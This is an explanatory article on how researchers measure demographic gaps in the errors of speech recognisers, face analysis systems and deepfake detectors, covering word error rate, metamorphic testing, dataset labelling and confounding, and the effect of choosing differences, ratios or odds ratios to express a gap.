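# Robustness gaps between demographic groups in speech recognition and face analysis

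## Speech recognisers, face-analysis systems and how their errors are compared

A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into written words. A face-analysis system, in the broad sense, takes a photograph or video frame and estimates where the face is, whose it is, whether the person looks male or female, or whether someone has manipulated the picture. Both often make more mistakes for some groups of people than for others. Developers usually measure these mistakes on good-quality recordings and pictures, but the public uses the systems in cars, on noisy streets, in poor light and while wearing makeup.

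A system has a robustness gap between two groups when worse conditions raise its errors more for one group than for the other. To look for such gaps, researchers alter recordings or face images in a controlled way, run the system on the originals and the altered copies, and compare the rise in errors between groups, such as men and women, or native and non-native speakers of English. The comparison needs an agreed way of counting errors, which differs between speech recognition and face analysis.

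### Word error rate

A speech recogniser outputs a string of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists factors that make errors more likely: a large vocabulary, people talking to each other rather than to a machine, a distant microphone or a noisy street, and an accent or dialect that the training recordings did not cover. Tests for robustness gaps typically vary the noise and compare speakers who differ in accent, sex or native language.

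The usual measure is the word error rate (WER). A person transcribes the recording by hand to make the reference transcript. The tester then lines up the recogniser's output with the reference, using as few changes as possible, and counts the substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words).

WER = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / (words in the reference transcript)

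Suppose a speaker says "please send the nurse to room nine" and the recogniser prints "please send a nurse room nine now".

| Reference | please | send | the | nurse | to | room | nine | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | please | send | a | nurse | | room | nine | now |
| Error | | | substitution | | deletion | | | insertion |

There are three errors against seven reference words, so the WER is 3/7, or 42.9%. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a recorded telephone call with six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion against 13 words, a WER of 76.9%. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words add to the number of errors but not to the number of reference words. If someone says "stop" and the recogniser prints "is top of", one substitution and two insertions against a single word give 300%.

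Before counting errors, testers normally standardise both texts. They remove "um" and "uh", write "$100" as "one hundred dollars", treat "I'm" and "I am" as the same, and settle on British or American spelling. This step can affect comparisons between groups. Without it, if a recogniser leaves out every "um" and the reference transcript keeps them, speakers who hesitate more get higher error counts, even though the omissions don't change their meaning.

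WER also gives every word the same weight. In the message to the nurse, dropping "to" raises WER as much as dropping "nine", though only the missing "nine" could send her to the wrong room. Jurafsky and Martin report that researchers generally agree a weighted measure would be better, but haven't agreed on one that works in every application.

### Four tasks on a face

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs public evaluations of face software, uses "face analysis" in a narrower sense. Its *What's Wrong With This Picture?* distinguishes face recognition, which aims to identify a person, from face analysis, which characterises the image. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021), a survey of more than 100 face datasets, divides the field more finely. Adding deepfake detection to its categories gives four tasks that researchers can test for robustness gaps.

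| Task | Output | Possible errors |
|---|---|---|
| Face detection | A box around each face in the picture | No box around a face; a box around something that is not a face |
| Face recognition | "Same person" or "different person", or a list of likely matches | No link between two photos of one person; a link between photos of two people |
| Attribute classification | A label such as "female" or an age | A label that differs from the reference label |
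| Deepfake detection | "Real" or "fake" | A manipulated face labelled real; a real face labelled fake |

In face detection, missed faces are the easiest errors to compare between demographic groups. A false detection, such as a box around a lampshade, belongs to no group. An image also has no fixed number of places where a face is absent, so testers need a further convention to calculate a rate of false detections.

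Face recognition is either verification, which checks one photo against another, as when a phone unlocks for its owner, or identification, which searches a collection for the closest match. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running summary of how recognition errors vary by age, sex and race, calls a failure to link two photos of one person a false negative and a wrong link between two people a false positive. False negatives depend strongly on image quality, which suffers when a dark-skinned face gets too little light, a fair-skinned face gets too much, or the camera isn't adjusted for a very tall or very short person. False positives arise mainly because different people can look alike, and they occur even in pristine images. Blurring or darkening the pictures should therefore mostly affect false negatives.

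Classification by attributes such as gender has no natural "positive" case, so testers report the share of wrong labels, usually separately for each group. This share is reliable only if the reference labels are, and Raji and Fried count gender and race among the contested attributes that evaluators rarely question.

A deepfake is a face image or video forged with machine learning, typically by putting one person's face over another's. In the usual design of a deepfake detector, described in *FairReL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a classifier computes the probability that an image is fake, and the system labels the image fake when that probability exceeds a chosen threshold. *Fairness Evaluation in Deepfake Detection Models using Metamorphic Testing* (Pu, Kuan and colleagues, 2022) counts a detected fake as a true positive, a missed fake as a false negative, a real image labelled fake as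 a false positive, and a real image labelled real as a true negative.

Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

False positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

Recall is the share of fakes that the detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of real images that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually produces more false positives.

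Overall accuracy can hide differences between groups in both recall (the share of fakes caught) and false positive rate (the share of real images flagged as fake). In an invented example, a deepfake detector is tested on 100 fake and 100 real images of men, and the same numbers for women. It catches 90 of the fakes showing men and flags 5 of the real images. For women, it catches 95 fakes and flags 10 real images. Its accuracy is 92.5% for each sex (185 of 200 images), but it is twice as likely to label a real image fake if it shows a woman. To deal with this, *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026) measures the gaps between groups in recall and in false positive rate, and uses the larger of the two as its main fairness measure.

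### Clean gap and robustness gap

A system can score well on a test set and still perform poorly in use. Raji and Fried did their survey because academic studies kept reporting near-perfect results on benchmark images while real-world pilots failed. Altering the test material is one way to bring it closer to the conditions of use.

A perturbation is a controlled change to a recording or image, such as added noise or synthetic makeup. The clean error is the system's error rate on the unaltered material. A group's degradation is its error rate after the perturbation minus its clean error. If a study reports a measure on which higher is better, the tester first converts it to an error rate, so a recall of 90% becomes a miss rate of 10%. Two gaps between groups A and B need separate names.

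Clean gap = clean error of B − clean error of A

Robustness gap = degradation of B − degradation of A

Testers alter a copy of each recording, rather than collect new recordings on a real street, because the copy keeps the speaker, the words and the microphone the same. Any rise in errors within a group then comes from the alteration. The two groups may still differ in other ways. If one group recorded at home and the other in a studio, their errors may rise by different amounts because of the rooms as much as the voices.

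*AequeVox* (Rajan, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, 2021), a framework for testing speech recognisers, illustrates the problem with an example in which men and women get about the same service at home. On a noisy street, the service drops notably for the women and hardly at all for the men. The table gives invented word error rates for this case and two others, with the gaps in percentage points.

| Case | A, quiet room | A, noisy street | B, quiet room | B, noisy street | Clean gap | Robustness gap |
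|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 10% | 30% | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10% | 25% | 20% | 30% | 10 | −5 |

In case 1, the recogniser makes 10 errors per 100 words for both groups in the quiet room. On the street, it makes 30 for group B and 14 for group A. The error rate rises by 20 points for B and 4 for A, so the robustness gap is 16 points.

Case 2 is the reverse. The noise adds 10 points to each group's error, so there is no robustness gap, but the recogniser still has a higher error for B in both places. In case 3, B has the higher error both in the room and on the street, even though the robustness gap is negative. The noise raises A's error more than B's, but not by enough to close the gap that existed in the room.

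This happens because the robustness gap equals the gap between the groups on the street minus the gap in the quiet room. It measures how much the perturbation widened or narrowed the gap, not how large the gap was to begin with. If a study publishes only the robustness gap, readers cannot tell case 2 from a recogniser that treats everyone alike. The comparison also depends on whether changes in error are measured as differences or ratios. Measured as ratios, A's error doubled in case 2 while B's rose by only half.

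### Checking a relation when nobody knows the right answer

Calculating any of these error rates requires the right answers, which are often unknown. A company may hold thousands of hours of recorded speech without a transcript, and Rajan and colleagues note that writing transcripts by hand is laborious and expensive. Software engineers call a way to tell whether an output is correct a test oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem.

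Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test programs whose output is hard to check. They used each test whose output looked right to build further tests, whereas testers had generally set such tests aside as having no further use. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a network of two-way roads. On a large network, nobody can easily confirm that the answer is the shortest. But the tester can swap the start and the destination and run the program again, and the distance must stay the same. In their worked case, a faulty program gives 34 as the distance from c to a. Running it again from a to c, and in two stages from c to b and from b to a, exposes the fault without anyone working out the true distance.

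The rule that the two distances must agree is a metamorphic relation, meaning a rule about how the output should behave when the tester changes the input. For a speech recogniser, the rule might be that adding light traffic noise should not change the transcript. For a deepfake detector, Pu and colleagues use the rule that makeup should not change the verdict. They argue that makeup alters the colours of a face but does not transfer one person's features to another, so it cannot turn a real image into a deepfake.

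The relation applies only if the perturbation does not change the correct answer. If the noise were so loud that a human listener could not make out the words, a changed transcript would not be evidence of a fault in the recogniser. A system can also satisfy the relation and still be wrong, as when a recogniser transcribes "nine" as "wine" both with and without the noise. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023), a study of why programs violate such relations, likewise cautions that finding no violation does not mean the software is free of faults.

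One violation is enough to show that a route-finder is faulty, but a speech recogniser is a statistical model and will change an occasional word under almost any noise. Testers therefore measure how often its output changes, or how much its error rate rises, over many recordings.

*PSALM* (2025), a paper on choosing test cases, points out that the method remains useful when the right answers are available. Among studies of robustness gaps, AequeVox needs no transcripts, whereas the makeup experiment by Pu and colleagues used images already labelled real or fake.

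### From robustness test to fairness test

Checking whether noise raises a recogniser's errors is a robustness test. It becomes a fairness test when the tester splits the speakers into groups, calculates how much the recogniser's performance degrades for each, and requires the results to be close. Rajan and colleagues write this requirement as |D₁ − D₂| ≤ τ, where D₁ and D₂ are the two groups' degradations and τ (tau) is a tolerance that the tester sets. A difference above τ counts as a violation of fairness.

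Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers, contrast this with a more common approach, in which the tester changes the sensitive attribute itself. For instance, two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's gender should get the same decision. That works well when gender is one entry on a form, but gender is hard to isolate in a voice, as Rajan and colleagues observe. Testers of speech recognisers can instead leave each speaker's voice as it is, change something unrelated to group membership, such as the background noise, and compare the groups afterwards. This tests whether groups get equal treatment on average, but it cannot show whether the system would have treated a particular speaker differently had she been a man.

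Chen and colleagues' survey traces the idea to 2020 work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who compared gender classifiers' error rates across groups before and after synthesising altered faces. AequeVox applied the idea to speech recognition in 2021, and Pu and colleagues applied it to deepfake detectors in 2022, using makeup as the alteration. By then, fairness testers had given less attention to speech recognition than to written language or images.

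## Choosing the speakers, the faces and the group labels

Before altering any recordings or pictures, a tester decides whose voices or faces to use, what the speakers say, and how to sort people into groups. Poor choices can create a gap the system did not cause or hide one it did. Most of the evidence on speech comes from tests on unaltered recordings, but it matters for robustness gaps too, because a group's degradation is an average over the people tested.

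### Who assigns the label

The simplest way to get a label is to ask the person recorded. Fair-Speech, a dataset that Meta released for comparing speech recognisers across groups, gets all its labels this way. In *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe how 593 people in the United States were paid to record voice commands and stated their own age, gender, ethnicity, income and first language.

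An outside rater can also assign the label. Casual Conversations, an earlier Meta dataset, contains videos of 3,011 paid participants talking about everyday topics. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants gave their own age and gender, but trained annotators judged their skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest).

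Skin tone labels assigned by raters suit tests of face software, because a camera records skin tone, but are less well suited to tests of speech recognition, because a microphone does not. Liu and colleagues found that one speech recogniser had a word error rate of 27.5% for speakers with skin type I and 37.5% for those with type V. They do not think skin tone affects speech directly, and treat it as a stand-in for unmeasured characteristics that do. The result therefore shows a gap but gives a developer little idea of what to fix.

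Classifiers are the cheapest way to label large collections, but they make mistakes, possibly more for some groups than for others. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan used a classifier to label 100,000 computer-generated faces by race and gender. They used those labels to build new faces, which they then asked people to rate.

Random labelling mistakes tend to make gaps look smaller. Suppose that noise adds 4 points to group A's WER and 10 points to group B's, a robustness gap of 6 points. If the groups are the same size and a fifth of each carries the other group's label, the measured rises are 5.2 and 8.8 points, and the measured gap is only 3.6 points.

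Labels can also be missing or too broad. In Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers reading sentences aloud, speakers choose whether to describe themselves. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* (2025) has no gender label for 39% of its English clips and no age label for 36%. Testers can compare only the speakers who answered, who may differ from the rest. When Meta introduced a successor to Casual Conversations, it observed that researchers had typically found gaps only for the categories included in public datasets.

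Group labels can be too broad. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026), a guide to testing recognisers on different groups of speakers, gives the example of a dataset whose "Asian" dialect category combines speakers from southern and eastern Asia. It also cites a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, in which five commercial recognisers made about twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers. But Black speakers from Rochester, New York, had error rates comparable to those of the White speakers, so the average for Black speakers depended on which cities the recordings came from.

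### How many people stand behind the clips

A dataset can contain many clips from few people. *Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset*, by Sekkat, Leroy and colleagues, describes a set of 170,000 clips of music requests from 1,038 speakers, about 160 each. Fair-Speech has 26,471 clips from 593 speakers, about 45 each. Its 749 clips from Middle Eastern or North African speakers come from only 17 people, so one person with a faulty microphone would affect about 6% of that group's clips.

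Herron and colleagues therefore recommend calculating an error rate for each speaker first, then averaging over the speakers in a group. This stops talkative participants from dominating the result. It also shows how little evidence there is for small groups. In their worked example, a tester needs about 35 speakers per group to detect a 10-point difference in WER, however many clips each speaker records. Two of the seven ethnic groups in Fair-Speech have fewer speakers than that. Casual Conversations is a more extreme case, with only about 12 minutes of speech from people who gave their gender as "other". One recogniser's WER was 60% for this group, against 32% for women and 37% for men, but there is too little speech to tell whether that figure would hold for other people.

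Combining demographic labels can reveal differences that single labels hide, but it leaves less data for each group. Herron and colleagues cite work on Dutch in which the gap between the sexes was smallest among children, which a comparison of all male speakers with all female speakers would have missed. Fair-Speech has four age bands, two genders, seven ethnic groups and three income bands, which give 168 combinations with an average of three to four speakers each. In Casual Conversations, three age bands and six skin types give 18 combinations. The dataset has 22 hours of speech from people with skin type I, so splitting that speech by age would leave roughly 7 hours per band if the ages were evenly spread.

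One remedy is to merge groups. Herron and colleagues suggest treating middle-aged speakers as one group, because voices change little in middle age, and pooling rare first languages as "other". Merging gives a more stable average but can hide poor performance on one of the merged groups.

### The same sentences for everyone

Some sentences are harder to transcribe than others. The English part of Common Voice draws on 1.7 million sentences, so one volunteer may read about a route back to Bethesda and another about critiques of Neo-Confucianism. Easy and hard sentences roughly balance out in a large group but may not in a small one. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, a test of nine recognisers, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) accepted accent groups with as few as 50 clips.

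If everyone reads the same sentences, the difficulty of the words cannot explain a difference between groups. Fair-Speech does not suit a test that needs identical sentences, because it keeps the topics similar but not the words. Veliche and colleagues gave participants broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song or make plans with friends, and the participants answered in their own words. Meta's page for the dataset calls the commands "unscripted". Ginjala and colleagues describe Fair-Speech as a dataset in which everyone reads the same sentences and conclude that any differences in WER on it must come from the sound of the speech or from the recogniser, but differences in wording could also contribute.

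Herron and colleagues measured how much vocabulary varied by counting the words in each speaker's commands that were not in a standard English dictionary. The share of these words differed little between the larger groups, so vocabulary is unlikely to have caused the biggest gaps. However, the count does not measure grammar or sentence length.

Veliche and colleagues avoided a script because people reading aloud pause in different places than in natural speech, and may mispronounce names they don't know. A script also removes differences in grammar. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, measured the effect of such differences on five recognisers, using 10,036 utterances from interviews with 223 African American speakers. They compared leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", with dropping a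 final consonant, as in "tes" for "test". Leaving out the verb had the larger effect on the WER of the whole utterance, while dropping the consonant mainly affected the transcription of that one word.

A script that contains "she is happy" would remove the more damaging of the two features. It would still capture differences in pronunciation, which can be large. Mojarad and Tang note that in Koenecke and colleagues' study the racial gap was as wide on identical phrases as on the rest of the speech. A test with fixed sentences thus measures only how well the recogniser handles different voices and accents. Free speech adds the effects of word choice and grammar, which also occur when people use a real product. Herron and colleagues let the tester choose either method, provided the choice is deliberate.

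### When one label stands in for another

In Ginjala and colleagues' test on Fair-Speech, native English speakers had the highest error rates of the main language groups with most recognisers. With OpenAI's widely used recogniser Whisper-large-v3, their WER was 8.2%, against 3.8% for native Mandarin speakers. The researchers attribute this to the group's ethnic make-up. Native English speakers in Fair-Speech are disproportionately Black or Native American, and Black speakers had the highest WER with all nine recognisers.

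The explanation works well for some recognisers. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a WER of 8.5% for Black speakers, 2.8% for White speakers and 5.1% for native English speakers overall. The explanation is incomplete for Whisper-large-v3, whose WER for White speakers was 9.4%, higher than its average for native English speakers, so replacing Black speakers with White ones would hardly have improved that average.

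The same mechanism can produce a robustness gap. Suppose that noise adds 12 points to the WER of Black speakers and 4 points to that of White speakers, and that it affects men and women of the same ethnicity equally. If half of the men and a quarter of the women in the test are Black, and the rest are White, noise raises the men's WER by 8 points and the women's by 6. The test would show a robustness gap of 2 points between the sexes, although sex made no difference.

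Herron and colleagues looked for effects of this kind in Fair-Speech, using three recognisers. They first compared whole groups, as most studies do. They then compared speakers who differed in one label and matched on the others, such as men and women of the same age band, ethnicity, income and first language. When comparing first languages, they matched on ethnicity alone, because matching on the other labels too would have left too few speakers.

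| Label | Comparing whole groups | Matching on other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Speakers aged 31 to 45 have the most errors | No consistent difference |
| Gender | Men have about twice the error rate of women | No consistent difference |
| Ethnicity | Black speakers have the most errors | Black speakers still do worse, White speakers better |
| First language | Several non-native groups do better than native English speakers | Only Black native English speakers do worse |

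The large difference between two middle-aged groups suggests that they differ in something other than age, since voices change little in middle age. Veliche and colleagues attributed the gender gap to women's tendency to speak in a more standard way, citing research. But in their data, men supplied many more of the clips from Black speakers than women did, and Herron and colleagues think this is probably part of the cause.

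The ethnic mix of the men and women may also explain a puzzle in Ginjala and colleagues' results. Men's WER was up to 2.4 times women's on Fair-Speech, but the two differed by at most 12% on Common Voice. Ginjala and colleagues argue that Fair-Speech's identical sentences revealed a gap that Common Voice's varied sentences had masked. That explanation is less plausible, because the Fair-Speech sentences were not identical.

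Matching leaves few people in most combinations of labels, and women had much higher error rates than men in some combinations and much lower rates in others. The absence of an average difference is therefore weaker evidence that gender never matters than Herron and colleagues imply. Small groups can also exaggerate a gap. Whisper did worst on a combination made up of Native Hawaiian speakers, though it generally did much better on speakers of that ethnicity than on Black speakers.

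They also removed speakers whose error rates were more than three standard deviations from the average, and recommend doing so, reasoning that such rates probably reflect something peculiar to the individual. But if a recogniser fails completely on a few people, and most of them belong to one group, removing them hides the problem the test should find. It is safer to report results with and without these speakers.

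### Recording quality as a rival explanation

Groups may also differ in how they were recorded. Koenecke and colleagues took their Black speakers from one collection of interviews, the Corpus of Regional African American Language, and their White speakers from another, recorded in California. In the sample that Mojarad and Tang used from the first corpus, 108 of the 223 speakers were interviewed between 1966 and 1969, and the rest between 2003 and 2019. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, call this problem "confounding by provenance", meaning that a recording's source gets mixed up with the speaker's group.

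If one group's recordings are noisier to begin with, adding noise at the same setting to both groups gives that group a harder test. Testers usually set the noise level by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech relative to the noise in decibels (dB). At 10 dB, the speech is ten times as powerful as the noise. Suppose that group A's recordings start at 30 dB and group B's at 10 dB, and that the tester treats each recording as pure speech and adds noise at 10 dB. Group A's recordings end up at almost exactly 10 dB, but group B's end up at about 6.8 dB because they still contain their original noise.

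In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (September 2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tried to separate the effects of recording quality and ethnicity in Fair-Speech, whose speakers recorded themselves on mobile devices. They tested versions of Whisper that had been compressed to run on cheaper hardware. They estimated each clip's signal-to-noise ratio, fitted a straight line relating word error rate to that ratio, and tested whether the error still varied with ethnicity after subtracting the part the line predicted.

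It did in all 34 combinations of model and compression setting. The max/min ratio, the WER of the worst-served ethnic group divided by that of the best-served, was also larger after the adjustment in every case, by 15% on average. The authors conclude that the unadjusted figures slightly understate the disparity.

The 34 results are not fully independent, because they all use the same recordings and related models. The growth in the ratio also needs cautious reading, because a ratio grows whenever an adjustment subtracts the same amount from both groups' figures. For example, 10% against 4% is a ratio of 2.5, but 9% against 3% is a ratio of 3, even though the difference is 6 points both times. The persistence of the ethnicity effect is therefore more informative than the growth in the ratio.

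SNR is also only a partial measure of recording quality. Speech recorded in a bare, echoing kitchen or distorted by a cheap microphone can have a high SNR and still be hard to transcribe. Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that their check captures neither echo nor microphone distortion. They did not run a proposed further check of how good the recordings sound to listeners. They accept that only recordings made under controlled conditions could rule out the remaining differences.

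Herron and colleagues recommend giving every group the same distribution of recording quality, and they dropped all Fair-Speech clips below 10 dB. This is right for testing how a recogniser handles different voices. However, they also point out that people on low incomes may be more likely to have noisy surroundings or old equipment. If so, equalising the recordings removes a disadvantage those people would face when using the product, so a tester who wants to predict how well it will work in real use should also report the unequalised result.

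### Synthetic faces that differ in one attribute

Photographs have the same problem. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark consists of portraits of African and Scandinavian members of parliament. Researchers used it to show that commercial gender classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women. But almost none of the light-skinned women in the benchmark have short hair, so a classifier that mistakes short-haired women for men would make more errors on dark-skinned women even if skin tone itself had no effect.

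Software can generate pictures of the same woman with different skin colours, which photography cannot do. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues made such pictures for *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), using a face generator, a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face.

1. They generated faces at random and had people rate each one for attributes such as skin colour, hair length, age and gender.
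2. They fitted a simple model that predicts each attribute from the list of numbers. This gave them a direction in which to shift the numbers to change that attribute.
3. They adjusted the directions so that changing one attribute would disturb the others as little as possible.
4. They produced 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set covers every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.
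5. People rated the finished faces, and their ratings, rather than the intended attributes, served as the correct answers. Raters saw some faces as male that the researchers had meant to look female.

After removing unsuitable pictures and faces that looked underage, the researchers tested two gender classifiers of their own on 5,335 images. On the parliamentary portraits, both classifiers had made the most errors on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the synthetic faces, skin colour had a negligible effect once the researchers accounted for the other attributes. Hair length, age, facial hair, makeup and gender had significant effects.

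The results from the portraits suggest training on more pictures of dark-skinned women, while those from the synthetic faces suggest training on more pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races. The synthetic-face results do not rule out bias against dark-skinned women in the commercial systems, because Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test those systems on the synthetic faces.

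Liang and colleagues extended the method to face recognition in 2023. They started with 100 random faces and made six versions of each, covering two genders and three races (White, Black and East Asian). They then changed the pose, lighting, age and expression of every version, which produced 10,200 images in total. They turned every head by the same angles, so the robustness test applies the same perturbation to every group.

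Synthetic faces don't depict real people, so nobody knows for certain whether two of them show "the same" person. Liang and colleagues had nine people score each of 48,000 pairs, discarded the two highest and two lowest scores, and averaged the rest. All three recognition systems they tested had their lowest errors on White faces. One did markedly worse on Black women when the pose changed.

Collected photographs rarely allow comparisons like these, because a tester cannot vary one attribute and hold the rest still, and some combinations of attributes hardly occur. Synthetic faces also avoid most of the privacy problems of collecting real ones. The price is realism, and an imperfect grip on what changes:

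- **Visible faults.** More than 70% of Liang and colleagues' images looked real or probably real to the raters, which leaves a sizeable minority that did not. They removed the least convincing ones, but even subtle faults can affect a classifier.
- **Unwanted changes.** Balakrishnan and colleagues' generator often added a beard when they lengthened a man's hair, which may be why long hair did not raise the error rate for men. It also tended to add earrings when they turned a dark-skinned man into a woman, and a classifier could use the earrings as a clue.
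- **Limits of the generator.** It tends to produce White faces and has difficulty with faces unlike those in its training pictures. The groups with too few photographs may also be those it draws least well.
- **Dependence on raters.** People generally find it harder to tell apart faces from groups other than their own. Liang and colleagues could not ensure that their raters came from different parts of the world, although they saw no sign of this bias in the ratings.

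Ratings help with the unwanted changes only if researchers think to ask raters about them. After Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed the earrings, they could have raters record them and could then account for them in the analysis.

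## Calculating the gap and ruling out chance

Testing a system on both the original and the altered material gives each group two error rates. Researchers use several formulas to combine these rates into a single figure for the gap, and the choice of formula can affect whether the perturbation appears to have widened the gap. The gap may also be partly due to chance, because a different set of volunteers would have produced different error rates.

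### Five measures of one result

Suppose a speech recogniser has a WER of 5% for group A and 10% for group B on clean recordings. When the tester adds noise, these rise to 10% for A and 18% for B. The table applies five measures to these results. In the formulas, A and B are the two groups' error rates, and the last row assumes groups of equal size.

| Measure | Formula | Clean | With noise | Effect of the noise |
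|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | B − A | 5 points | 8 points | 3 points wider |
| Max/min ratio | B / A | 2.0 | 1.8 | multiplied by 0.9 |
| Log ratio | ln(B / A) | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.11 lower |
| Odds ratio | [B / (1 − B)] / [A / (1 − A)] | 2.11 | 1.98 | multiplied by 0.94 |
| Relative gap | (B − A) / average error | 67% | 57% | 10 points lower |

Judged by the difference, the noise widened the gap. Judged by the other four measures, it narrowed the gap.

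The change in the difference, here 3 points, is the robustness gap. Rajan and colleagues count a gap as a violation of fairness when it exceeds a tolerance τ, and they tried tolerances of 1, 5, 10 and 15 points. The gap in the example is a violation only at 1 point. In their tests, they counted 499 violations against Korean speakers at a tolerance of 1 point, but 75 at 15 points. Because the choice of tolerance can change the count this much, a tester should make it before seeing the results, based on how many extra errors would matter to users.

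Ginjala and colleagues, who compare groups by the max/min ratio, measure the effect of a perturbation with an amplification ratio.

Amplification ratio = max/min ratio under the perturbation / max/min ratio on clean input

In the example this is 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.9, and a value below 1 means that the relative gap shrank. They prefer ratios to differences because a ratio does not depend on the overall level of error. For example, error rates of 2% and 4% give a ratio of 2.0, and so do 20% and 40%. But neither the max/min ratio nor the amplification ratio shows which group has which error rate. If noise raised group A's error from 5% to 20% and left group B's at 10%, the max/min ratio would be 2.0 before and after, so the amplification ratio would be 1, even though A's error had quadrupled and A had become the worst-served group.

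*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), a set of 114 difficult conditions for speech recognisers, measures the gender gap as the logarithm of women's WER divided by men's. Positive values mean more errors for women. The logarithm treats gaps in either direction alike. If women's rate is double men's on one dataset and half men's on another, the log ratios are 0.69 and −0.69, which average to zero. The plain ratios, 2 and 0.5, average to 1.25, as if women were worse off overall.

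Shah and colleagues average the error rates over all severities before taking the ratio, which gives the harshest severity the most influence. Suppose that in mild noise the rates are 6% for women and 3% for men, and in severe noise they are 60% for both. The averages are 33% and 31.5%, so the log ratio is only 0.05, even though women's error rate is twice men's in mild noise.

The odds of an error are the share of cases that go wrong divided by the share that go right, so an error rate of 10% means odds of 10 to 90. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) compares groups by dividing one group's odds of good performance by the other's. If the odds for middle-aged people divided by the odds for older people are above 1, the detector performs better on middle-aged faces.

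An odds ratio leads to the same conclusion whether the tester counts errors or successes, but a plain ratio may not. In the example, B's error rate falls from 2.0 times A's in quiet to 1.8 times in noise, so the gap seems to shrink. The ratio of A's accuracy to B's, however, rises from 1.06 (95% against 90%) to 1.10 (90% against 82%), so the gap seems to grow. Odds ratios require a true share between 0 and 100%, and WER can exceed 100%, so they are better suited to missed faces and wrong labels than to transcripts.

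Herron and colleagues describe the relative gap, which many studies of speech recognisers report. It is the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates, as a percentage of the average error. The relative gap therefore depends on each group's share of the test speakers. With equal groups, the clean relative gap in the example is 67%. If A supplied nine-tenths of the speakers, the average error would be 5.5% and the relative gap 91%, even though neither group's error rate would change.

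### Why the difference grew while the ratio fell

A's error doubled, rising by 5 points. B's error would have to rise by 5 points to keep the difference the same, or double from 10% to 20%, a rise of 10 points, to keep the ratio the same. It rose by 8 points. Any rise between 5 and 10 points widens the difference and lowers the ratio, so both statements about the example are true.

The difference is the better guide to what users experience, because people who have to correct transcripts, or who depend on them in an emergency, are affected by the number of errors. For every 1,000 words spoken, the noise causes 50 extra errors for group A and 80 for group B.

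The ratio is better for comparing conditions or systems with very different error levels. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits to equal performance, argues that a difference can obscure disproportionate harm when errors are rare. Error rates of 1% and 3% are only 2 points apart, but one group's rate is three times the other's. The paper adds that ratios match how some regulations define unequal treatment.

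A ratio taken only on altered recordings does not isolate the effect of the perturbation. Suppose group A is men and group B is women. The log ratio is 0.69 in quiet and 0.59 in noise, so noise lowered it. The 0.59 alone might suggest that noise is especially hard on women.

Log ratio in noise = clean log ratio + ln(amplification ratio)

The clean log ratio measures the gap without noise, and only the last term, −0.11 here, measures how noise changes that gap. A recogniser that makes twice as many errors for women in a quiet room will have a positive log ratio in noise even if the noise doubles everyone's errors. Shah and colleagues conclude from their log ratios that models are more robust for men on some datasets and for women on others, but they would need to subtract the clean log ratios to support that.

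Dooley and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the detector's output on the original image as the correct answer. Each group's error on the original images is then zero by definition, and any difference between groups comes from the alteration. However, a face the detector misses in the original image never counts as an error.

### When everyone fails

The size of a gap also depends on how severe the perturbation is. Suppose the tester in the example keeps making the noise louder.

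| Noise | Error for A | Error for B | Difference | Max/min ratio | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% | 5 | 2.0 | |
| Moderate | 10% | 18% | 8 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Loud | 50% | 60% | 10 | 1.2 | 5 |
| Extreme | 90% | 92% | 2 | 1.02 | −3 |

In extreme noise the recogniser gets almost every word wrong for both groups. The robustness gap is negative only because B's error started higher and so rose less, which is a ceiling effect. The negative gap does not mean that the noise hurt A more than B. A recogniser that prints nothing has a WER of exactly 100% for every speaker, and a gender classifier that guesses at random is wrong half the time for every group.

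A recogniser can have a small gap between ethnic groups while being inaccurate for all of them, which Ginjala and colleagues call "low-accuracy parity". In their clean test, the older recogniser Wav2Vec2 had the smallest max/min ratio, 1.58, but its WER for Black speakers was 41.6%. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a ratio of 3.03 and a WER for Black speakers of 8.5%. A buyer who looked only at the ratio would choose Wav2Vec2, which makes almost five times as many errors for Black speakers, the worst-served group.

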